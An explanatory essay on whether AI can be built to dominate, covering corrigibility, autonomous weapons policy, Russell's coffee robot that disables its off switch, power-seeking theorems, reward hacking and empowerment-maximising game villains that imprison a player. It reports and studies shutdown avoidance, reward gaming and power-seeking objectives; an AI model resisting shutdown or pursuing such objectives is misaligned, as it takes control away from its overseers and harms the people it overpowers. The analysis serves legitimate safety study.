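# Can AI be built to dominate? Coded aims, military AI and the problem of switching it off

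## What does it mean to say that an AI is built to dominate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising objects, planning a route or writing a program. As these machines have grown more capable, researchers have argued about whether one might try to take power over people. One well-known answer is that no machine would, unless somebody gave it that aim. *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that intelligence supplies the means of reaching a goal but not the goal itself, and that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, which machines did not go through. On this view, people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, but the robots "will remain under our command".

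The usual reply is that somebody might well give a machine that aim. Armed forces seem most likely to want a machine that seeks to overcome people, since their job is to overcome opponents. Whether the reply succeeds depends a lot on what "dominate" means. A general who wants dominance over a rival power, an engineer who programs a missile to defeat its target and a novelist who imagines a computer that rules the world have different things in mind, and an argument about one of them is easily mistaken for an argument about another.

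### What a machine pursues

The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner want it to leave the floor clean, but they need to specify that goal more exactly. One way is to give the robot an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, which the robot then tries to make as high as possible. The number might be how many square metres of floor are free of dust at six in the evening. A robot that plans ahead would then choose a route it expects to leave forty square metres clean over one it expects to leave thirty. Things the rule leaves out don't count in themselves, so if it doesn't include a vase, the robot has no reason to steer round it, except that a broken vase would leave more to sweep up.

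Many present systems get their behaviour from training rather than from a rule they consult. The makers let the robot try things, score what it does, and adjust its inner workings so that behaviour with a high score, or reward, becomes more frequent. Suppose the robot earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up. It may learn to clean, or it may learn to tip its dustbin out on the carpet and collect the same dust again, which also earns points. Even a robot with a perfect record in the makers' test flat may have learned something narrower than cleaning, such as following the skirting board, because that was where the dust lay. What the makers want, what the reward measures and what the trained robot pursues can therefore differ. Researchers use the word alignment for the match between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend.

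A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with some other goal. For the vacuum cleaner the clean floor is final. The charged battery is instrumental, and so is the open bedroom door. To tell them apart, one can ask what the system would do if it got the one without the other: once somebody else has swept the bedroom, the robot has no further use for the door. (Words like "pursue" and "seek" carry no suggestion here that the machine feels anything. They describe which outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about.)

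An AI system might seek power, such as money, computers or influence over people, only as an instrument for some other task. A system that aims to dominate has a final goal of holding power over others or reducing the power they have. It would go on seeking power after every other task was done.

### Autonomous weapons and off switches

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the standing American policy, which contrasts such weapons with semi-autonomous ones that engage only the targets, or the particular groups of targets, that an operator has picked. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within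 90 days. Academic writers tend to distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, and a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot makes every decision about force, and some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

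Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its operators correct it, change its goals or switch it off. A corrigible vacuum cleaner stops when its owner presses the button, even if it hasn't finished cleaning. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls goals corrigible when they allow changes that people request through designated channels. Nate Soares and colleagues gave a broader definition in 2015, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. It also requires the system to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, to tend to repair a broken off switch, and to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

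### Three senses of domination

When officials speak of dominance, they usually mean that their own side should be much stronger than its rivals. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, told its staff to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance" and asked for designs whose parts engineers can swap quickly enough "to maintain overmatch". Overmatch is military jargon for an advantage so large that opponents stop using their own equipment or tactics because using them would mean defeat. In this sense, a state dominates its rivals, and AI is one of its tools.

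Even for the state, dominance figures in the memorandum as a means. The text quotes a presidential order that seeks AI dominance for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". One may doubt the sincerity of that, but either way the policy does not require a machine that cares who comes out on top. Its demands concern things like speed, for instance that the newest commercial models reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. Where the memorandum comes nearest to the question of what the machines themselves pursue, it presents a mismatch as a price worth paying: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Presumably this is alignment in the researchers' sense, though the memorandum does not define it.)

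People also use "domination" to describe a weapon's task, which is a much narrower meaning. Engineers design a missile or a drone to defeat an enemy, in practice a certain kind of target in a certain area for a certain time. The Department of Defense requires its autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or request more input from the operator. Defeating opponents is a limited task for such a machine, much like removing dust is for a vacuum cleaner.

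A weapon that chooses its own targets can count as autonomous whatever its designers intended, and whether or not it has a final goal. This follows from the working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons that a group of government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The group's chair reported the adoption to delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that the wording is based on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's primary function, or on the purpose for which its makers designed it, but had not adopted them.

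In the third sense, the aim to dominate proper, the machine's own final goal is power over others. This is the only sense in which the machine itself dominates. Such a machine would try to increase other people's obedience or helplessness. It would not distinguish its makers from their enemies unless someone had built that distinction into the goal. An army that ordered one would presumably want it to seek power only over the enemy, and would have to find a way to limit its goal accordingly.

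The Israeli Harpy drone shows that a state can seek superiority, and give a weapon the task of defeating an enemy, without the weapon itself seeking power. From the early 1990s, the Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition, as Just Security notes. A state buys such a drone to gain superiority in the air, because missile crews without radar struggle to see aircraft coming. The drone's task is to defeat the radars, but it has no goal of gaining power over anybody. It detects a radar signal, flies to the source and blows itself up there.

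Suppose the crews learn to fear the Harpy and keep their radars switched off. The air force then has what it wanted, an opponent too afraid to use its own equipment. The Harpy has nothing to attack because there is no signal to follow. The crews' submission matters a great deal to the people who launched the Harpy, but nothing inside the Harpy registers it.

So a government's wish for AI dominance does not by itself show that it wants an AI that aims to dominate. The wish may give the government a reason to want one, but that would need separate evidence. A hobbyist could also try to give a language model, an AI system trained on text, the goal of ruling people, without involving a state or a weapon.

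### Dominating and destroying

People who fear AI often conflate two outcomes that Scientific American names separately: our creations might become our "overlords", or they might "wipe us out altogether". Dominating people requires keeping them alive and under control, so killing them all would end the domination. A machine that killed everyone because they stood in the way of a building project would have destroyed people without ever having aimed for power over them.

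To destroy people, a machine has to find and hit them, but to dominate them it must also keep watch on them, make threats or offers that they believe, notice whether they comply, and hold back when they do. The same weapon can be used for both. The Harpy does this when it destroys one radar and frightens the crews of ten others into switching theirs off, but in that case the people who decide when to launch it and when to stop are the ones dominating.

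The distinction between dominating people and killing them blurs in one case. An aim to dominate can consist in reducing other people's power, and dead people have no power. A machine whose goal was to leave others with as little power as possible might therefore do best by killing them, whereas one whose goal was to have as many people as possible obey it would need them alive. Whether a system would try to kill people or keep them alive thus depends on exactly how somebody writes its goal.

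### The claim in four steps

The claim that people can build an AI to dominate concerns the machine's own final goal. It has four parts, and any one can be false while the others are true. An armed force might want such a machine and find that nobody can make it. An engineer might make one that stops at the press of a button. A machine with no aim to dominate might also be very hard to stop, so a failure of control is not by itself evidence of such an aim.

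1. **Someone can specify the aim.** "Power over others" has to become a rule that gives outcomes numbers, and the numbers must rise when the machine's power over others rises and not when something else does. This is mostly a matter of definition and mathematics. Researchers can test it by writing candidate rules down and looking for cases in which the numbers go wrong, before anybody builds anything.

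2. **Someone can put the aim into a working system.** A formula on paper is not yet a goal in a machine. A system that learns from rewards may learn something other than what its makers meant, as the vacuum cleaner did when it kept to the skirting board. The evidence has to come from experiments on trained systems, and in particular from what they do in situations that their training did not cover, or where power no longer helps with anything else.

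3. **Someone, above all an armed force, has reason to do so.** A reason to want superiority, or a weapon that wins, is not automatically a reason to want a machine that seeks power on its own account. What counts here is what armed forces ask for and buy, what developers reward combat systems for doing, and whether rulers, companies or private individuals might want something that soldiers do not.

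4. **The result would be hard to correct or stop.** Part of this depends on the machine. Many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals, as Hudson observes, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) traces such behaviour to badly specified goals in open-ended surroundings, with no need for malice. The rest depends on people and equipment: who holds the switch, whether the signal gets through when an enemy is jamming it, and whether a commander in the middle of a battle would be willing to send it.

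## Would an AI seek to dominate if nobody gave it that aim?

In "Don't Fear the Terminator", published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, respond to the fear that a machine might take over without anybody having meant it to. They argue that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and explain why people confuse the two. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals survive and breed, and fixed those ends as instincts in even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals could use their wits to rise in the group and leave more offspring. Intelligence and the urge to dominate therefore evolved together in us, and we tend to take them for one thing. The makers of an AI system, by contrast, can direct its intelligence to any goal they choose.

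Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Male elephants, however, often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain the difference in behaviour, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. This is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. But an intelligent being without the drive might still have some other reason to seek power.

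Zador and LeCun accepted that AI could do harm, and that armies of superintelligent robots, still under human command, might fight a third world war. They gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, as an example of a goal people could set for a machine, though an army could hardly use it for robots meant to fight people.

### The robot that fetches coffee

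LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other AI researchers soon objected. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. The objectors relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as money or staying in operation, help with almost any goal, so machines with very different final goals may pursue the same means. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such machines to drivers heading for different places, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel.

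Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward for fetching coffee and for nothing else. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Say the coffee is worth 1 point and the person would intervene one time in a hundred. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. So a robot that maximises its reward presses the button, although nobody gave it hatred, a survival instinct or a wish for power. It would still press the button if the chance of being switched off were one in a million, because nothing in the reward counts against pressing.

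Zador questioned whether this was the best solution. He argued that in realistic settings other people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so attacking people would make the robot less likely to get the coffee. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador then compared the murderous plan to answering "which two numbers add up to four?" with 642 and minus 638, which is a solution but not a natural or likely one.

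Both seem to be right. Attacking people is a poor plan for a machine they can punish, but that depends on who is stronger, which could change even if the machine's goals did not. The force field hurts nobody, but it leaves people unable to stop the machine.

LeCun first replied that the robot has a reason to survive only until it delivers the coffee, and after that anyone can turn it off. Survival is only an instrumental goal for the coffee robot, which distinguishes it from a machine with an aim to dominate. The reply works less well for tasks that never finish. Elliot Olds, another participant, had mentioned an AI meant to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and such a system would never have made enough.

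LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguard terms. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that nobody has a reason to leave out the brakes. In the toy problem, a safeguard term could be a 2-point penalty for pressing the button. The robot's expected score would then be minus 1 if it pressed the button and 0.99 if it left the person alone, so it would leave the person alone. LeCun also had remedies in mind in case the safeguards failed, including a second machine built to neutralise the first.

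Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that competent people do put bad objectives into very powerful systems. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a side effect and correcting it. They disagree partly about whether there will always be time to make the correction.

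LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the trained systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective. His claim is now out of date. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes agents built around language models, which take an objective from a user in ordinary words, plan how to reach it and adjust the plan as they go.

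### Who would design one?

Late in the exchange, LeCun wrote, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. People set up fossil-fuel companies to make a profit, and the danger to humanity was a by-product.

But if LeCun is right, our safety depends on nobody designing such a threat, and his reasons for confidence mostly concern mistakes. A competent engineer wouldn't forget to include safeguards, but that gives someone who wants a machine that overpowers people no reason to stop. The question then becomes who would design a dangerous machine, and why, rather than what machines would do by themselves.

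Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, had raised much the same worry earlier in the thread. He asked how we can guarantee that no single person will release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power. The AI would not have to be superintelligent. This worry also applies to machines that don't aim to dominate, since a person greedy for power might do better with an obedient one.

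LeCun restated his position on Twitter, writing that systems that take over "would have to be specifically designed to do so" and that we will obviously design them not to. A commenter in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* objected that this seems to dismiss the possibility of alignment failures. It also seems to assume that everyone able to build such a system would choose to design it not to take over.

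### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Russell's robot example shows that a particular reward can make it optimal to disable someone, but not how common such rewards are. Turner, Smith and colleagues studied that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They cite Zador and LeCun's article among the sceptical views they hoped to clarify.

They use Markov decision processes, the standard model of a machine that learns from rewards. Russell's toy problem is one too. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and that choice, sometimes along with chance, determines the next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

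Suppose an agent is designed only to maximize its average reward in the very long run, and it can end up in one of three places: room A, room B or shutdown, which it can never leave. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among these places in six ways. In two of them, shutdown gets the 3 and the optimal policy is to shut down. In the other four, a room gets the 3 and the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With a thousand rooms and a different reward for every place, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements, even though none of these reward functions gives any special weight to survival.

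The theorem generalises this kind of counting. It applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures open to it after another, and the agent can't reach either set of futures by a third route. If we take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, the action that leaves more futures open is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other action. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, with each shuffled version counting once.

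They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, if its reward function were random:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because it can't leave that state. An agent that can choose between two rooms and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

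Turner and colleagues also apply their results to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left means death and a frozen "game over" screen, while other directions leave thousands of ways the game could continue. An optimal player who maximises average reward tends not to go left, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's real scoring.

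The proof's relevance to real machines depends on its assumptions. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can't observe everything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points but expect the main conclusions to apply anyway. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than choosing one at random.

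The theorem also does not show that an AI that seeks power would dominate others. Pac-Man, for example, stays alive without gaining any power over the ghosts. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others.

### Wanting power, and wanting it enough

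Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to pursue it, because doing so would take a lot of time and might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of them, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems will want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without obliterating all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people living in those competing states.

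Thorstad also objects to the counting. Most shuffled versions of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. If we swap the numbers, robbing her has the higher value. But it isn't plausible that a person with ordinary values could easily have had the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to shuffle the values without making any of them likely. Thorstad thinks the same may hold for a capable system with reasonably good training.

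A further objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave, and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. That may offer an easy remedy for machines that avoid shutdown. Alternatively, a sophisticated machine might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it shows how much the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

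Thorstad's evidence from language models is weaker. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer, it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what people would object to, but not how a model would act if it had a task and tools and nobody raised the moral question.

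Even a strong desire for power need not be a desire to rule anyone. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination". A basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate it, because the players consent and the coach acts for their benefit. (Domination in this sense does not require a final goal of dominating. A machine could dominate people while it was pursuing something else.)

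The formula of Turner and colleagues measures something much closer to power-to. Tarsney gives an example in which several people have a great deal of this power without limiting one another. A group of friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each friend can therefore bring about any pizza. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one friend's power starts to limit another's. A machine whose goals match people's might likewise gain power without taking any from them, but the more its goals conflict with theirs, the more likely it is to need them out of the way.

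### Power by default

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are randomly selected from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for her. If she only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources she doesn't need would delay her. Across all possible desires, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. The three biases are modest. They make Sia more likely to choose an option than if she picked at random, but don't necessarily make that choice likely. Even the bias towards keeping her desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve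 its goals.

Tarsney responded to Gallow, and to an earlier statement of Thorstad's criticism, with a partial defence. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a decision tree of choices and chance events, with an outcome at the end of each path. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. Its preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and it chooses the option with the highest expected satisfaction.

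If one branch of the tree offers everything another branch does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If the branch expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a general resource like money might, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents pursue power by default is at least partly true.

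But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two abilities. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one in four, leaving each of the others at one in twelve. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the veto, because the boost would leave at least a one in twelve chance of that disaster. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a one in four chance instead of one in nine. So we can't predict which ability an agent will choose without knowing something about what it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

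The prediction is more reliable for an agent that has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power would let an agent get whatever it wanted, so most agents would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative where many powers hold one another in check, as in the present human world.

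These results don't depend on anyone having given the machine an aim to dominate, and they don't show that it would develop one. Zador and LeCun therefore seem to be right on that narrow point. But a machine can acquire a reason to seek power by accident, and that reason is strongest where people are least able to resist. The results also assume we don't know the agent's goals, and they don't establish that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble goals drawn at random.

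### Drives to submit

LeCun has proposed giving machines a drive to submit. In tweets quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that evolution gave humans drives for dominance or submission, whereas AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He added that political, business and military leaders already direct staff who are smarter than they are. Many of the replies were more about people than machines. Critics objected that people had used talk of hardwired hierarchy to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun answered that he did not believe in any natural hierarchy, only that human societies undeniably have hierarchies.

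*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton suggested giving AI models "maternal instincts", which he hoped would counter a tendency of AI to seek more control. In August 2025, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. In his design, a system can take only actions that serve the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails, the two most important being submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some simpler guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

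Russell and LeCun had argued in 2019 about whether anyone can specify such drives well enough. Russell saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them. He wanted machines to remain uncertain about what people value and to leave alone whatever they were unsure of. Bengio liked that approach, and hoped that machines could learn values instead of following hard rules. Even if LeCun's plan does work, a builder who can hardwire submission can presumably hardwire other drives too.

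In 2026 LeCun was as confident as before that people would stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He compares scientists and their future AI systems to doctoral supervisors and their students, except that students are supposed to become independent. He says "we will still be their boss" even if the systems are better at solving problems.

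LeCun does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, an idea he dismissed as "complete BS" in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* notes that he agrees with many safety researchers that models of this kind are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. If he is wrong about how capable they can become, his view that they are uncontrollable becomes a reason to worry.

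It also matters whom a machine submits to. In the conversation with Manyika, "we" are scientists directing research for the benefit of society, and they could probably settle most disagreements about what their assistants should do. In a war, both sides would give orders, and a robot soldier with a drive to submit to humans in general would have to obey the enemy too. An army would therefore want to restrict the drive to its own officers, and it would also need exceptions to the rule against running people over.

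## How could an aim to dominate be written as an objective function?

Someone who wanted the opposite of LeCun's drive to submit would have to write it as an objective function. The function could reward at least three things: beating an opponent, being as far ahead of the opponent as possible, or having power while the opponent has little. Each is closer to domination than the one before it, and harder to compute.

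### Winning

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess can be scored this way, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and minus 1 for a loss. *SPIRAL* (2025), which describes a method for training language models on games, gives the general condition as r₀ + r₁ = 0 for every pair of actions in every state of the game, where r₀ and r₁ are the two players' rewards.

Developers already train language models this way, though not for conquest. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new two-player games of placing pieces, betting and negotiating over resources, then trained a smaller model on them. The smaller model first learned to imitate games that a larger one had played, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. In the final stage, it played against a copy of itself for rewards of 1, 0 and minus 1, and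 its score rose to 64.9. Most of the gain therefore came from imitation, with competition adding 2.4 points.

Winning a game is a rather weak version of an aim to dominate. A narrow win scores the same as a rout, and the opponent's helplessness after the game adds nothing to the score. The rules also define what counts as a win, so a chess program gains no points for harming its opponent outside the game.

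In a zero-sum game, one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, so maximizing one's own score and minimizing the opponent's lead to the same moves. Nobody can tell from the play which of these aims a trained player has learned. The two aims lead to different moves only when the player meets a situation where both sides could gain.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect that a lot of zero-sum training could push a system towards spite. This is a hypothesis rather than an experimental result. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. They suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm.

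### Being ahead

A builder can also write a preference for the other side's loss straight into the objective:

U = own score − β × other's score

The number β sets how much the other player's score matters. At 0 the machine maximises only its own score, and at 1 it maximises only the gap between the two scores. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) takes this "degree of spite" from Morgan and Steiglitz, who define spite as "the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more". If both players maximise the gap, any game becomes zero-sum, because one player's lead is the other's deficit.

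In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) show the effect with a table of payoffs. A player chooses among four options, which give the player and a peer 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. A player who cares only about its own score takes the 5. Once β, the weight it gives to reducing the peer's score, passes 1/6, it takes 4 and leaves the peer with 1. Above 2/3 it takes 2 so that the peer loses two, and above 3/4 it loses a point so that the peer loses six.

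Ramamoorthy and colleagues put choices of this kind to eight language models. Some gave up points of their own to cut the peer's advantage, while others took as much as they could for themselves. Asked directly, the models mostly denied any such tendency. I would not lean on this too heavily as evidence of spite:

 the prompts told them whether they were ahead or behind, so the choices may reflect how each model understood the exercise rather than a settled preference.

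Economists have used the same objective for people. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, studied bidders who maximise a weighted difference between their own profit and their competitors'. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 60 to you and 100 to your rival, who bids 100. If you bid 60, your rival makes a profit of 40. If you bid 80, that profit falls to 20, but you risk winning and paying more than 60 if your rival bids between 60 and 80 instead. Brandt and colleagues found that if bidders care even slightly about reducing others' profits, and still care about their own, this kind of auction brings in more money than one where winners pay their own bids.

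An agent can benefit from spite without being wicked. Brandt and colleagues give the example of closed markets, where a competitor's loss is likely to bring future gains. Standard models of evolution rule out spite because selection favours whoever gets the highest payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz, however, proposed a model in which success depends on doing better than the individuals one meets. A developer who runs a tournament and keeps only the top program creates similar conditions, because a program can win by lowering the others' scores. Macé and colleagues therefore recommend choosing programs by their absolute scores.

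Unlike winning, being ahead has no natural end, because a lead can always grow. But the objective gives the machine a reason to reduce only what the score measures in its rivals. If the score is money, the machine tries to make its rivals poor, and poor rivals may still be able to organise, refuse orders or unplug the machine. For the objective to target their power, someone has to define a numerical measure of power.

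### Power in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a number in 2005 and called it empowerment. It measures how much an agent's choice of actions can change what the agent will later perceive. A game character that can bring about eight different views of its surroundings has 3 bits of empowerment, because picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no decisions. If it can bring about only two views, it has 1 bit. It has none if it sees the same thing whatever it does, or if the view changes at random regardless of its actions.

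The general formula also covers actions that sometimes fail:

Eⁿ(r) = max I(Sₜ₊ₙ ; Aₜⁿ | r)

Here r is the present state of the world, Aₜⁿ is the agent's next n actions, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what its sensors register n steps from now. I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions give about the sensor reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could bring about, whether or not it does. An agent that can pull one of two reliable levers with different effects has an empowerment of 1 bit. If each lever has the other's effect one time in ten, that falls to about 0.53 bits.

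A machine can use this number as its only objective. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue on purely theoretical grounds that such an agent seeks power as a direct result of its objective. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, it prefers the one that gives it more control. Power is then a final goal, whereas in the power-seeking theorem it is a means. This is still power-to rather than power-over, since an agent alone on an island could have plenty of it. A builder who wants domination has to include someone else in the objective.

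Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, did that for computer games. They wanted villains that would keep behaving sensibly when a designer changed the level or gave them new abilities. Their villain chooses the action with the highest value of

α_A × own empowerment + α_P × player's empowerment + α_T × influence on the player

The weights α are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 by default, so the villain benefits as much when the player loses one bit as when the villain gains one. Influence, which Guckelsberger and colleagues call transfer empowerment, measures how much the villain's actions can change what the player perceives. It is included to keep the villain close enough to have an effect.

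Before each move, the villain predicts where each of its possible actions would leave the game at the player's next turn. It calculates the player's empowerment there, looking three steps ahead. It then treats all the player's possible replies as equally likely and calculates its own empowerment and its influence one turn later. All three figures are expected values because the outcomes are uncertain.

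### A villain in a small dungeon

The game takes place on a grid of tiles, and the player wins by reaching a particular tile. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a rule that makes a character's actions fail more often as its health drops. Without that rule, a wound would hardly affect a calculation that covers only the next three steps.

In one arena, a wall with gaps at the sides separated the two characters, and the villain could shoot. With the default weights, the villain stayed in its own half, where it had room to move, but killed the player with two shots if the player came in. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this villain an opportunist. When they set the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and cut the weight on the villain's own empowerment to 0.1 or less, they got a "daredevil" that chased the player even when this reduced its own empowerment.

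In the most telling experiment, both characters stood on a platform surrounded by lava. A villain that could only walk moved up close and blocked the player's path. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back until the player died. Guckelsberger and colleagues then gave it the ability to heal the player by one point per turn, which one would expect a villain to ignore. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it began healing them just enough to keep them alive and too little for them to get back to the platform.

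The villain took the player prisoner, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Controlling a living player increased the villain's own empowerment, and a player stuck in lava had very little empowerment. When Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced the weight on the villain's own empowerment, it let the player die.

The villain adapted in other ways too. When it could fly and the player could fight only at close range, it escaped over the lava, then returned to shoot from a distance. In a level with gun turrets, it stepped on the triggers that made them fire at the player. If the player came near, it went over to attack in person, unless it was low on health, in which case it shot from where it was.

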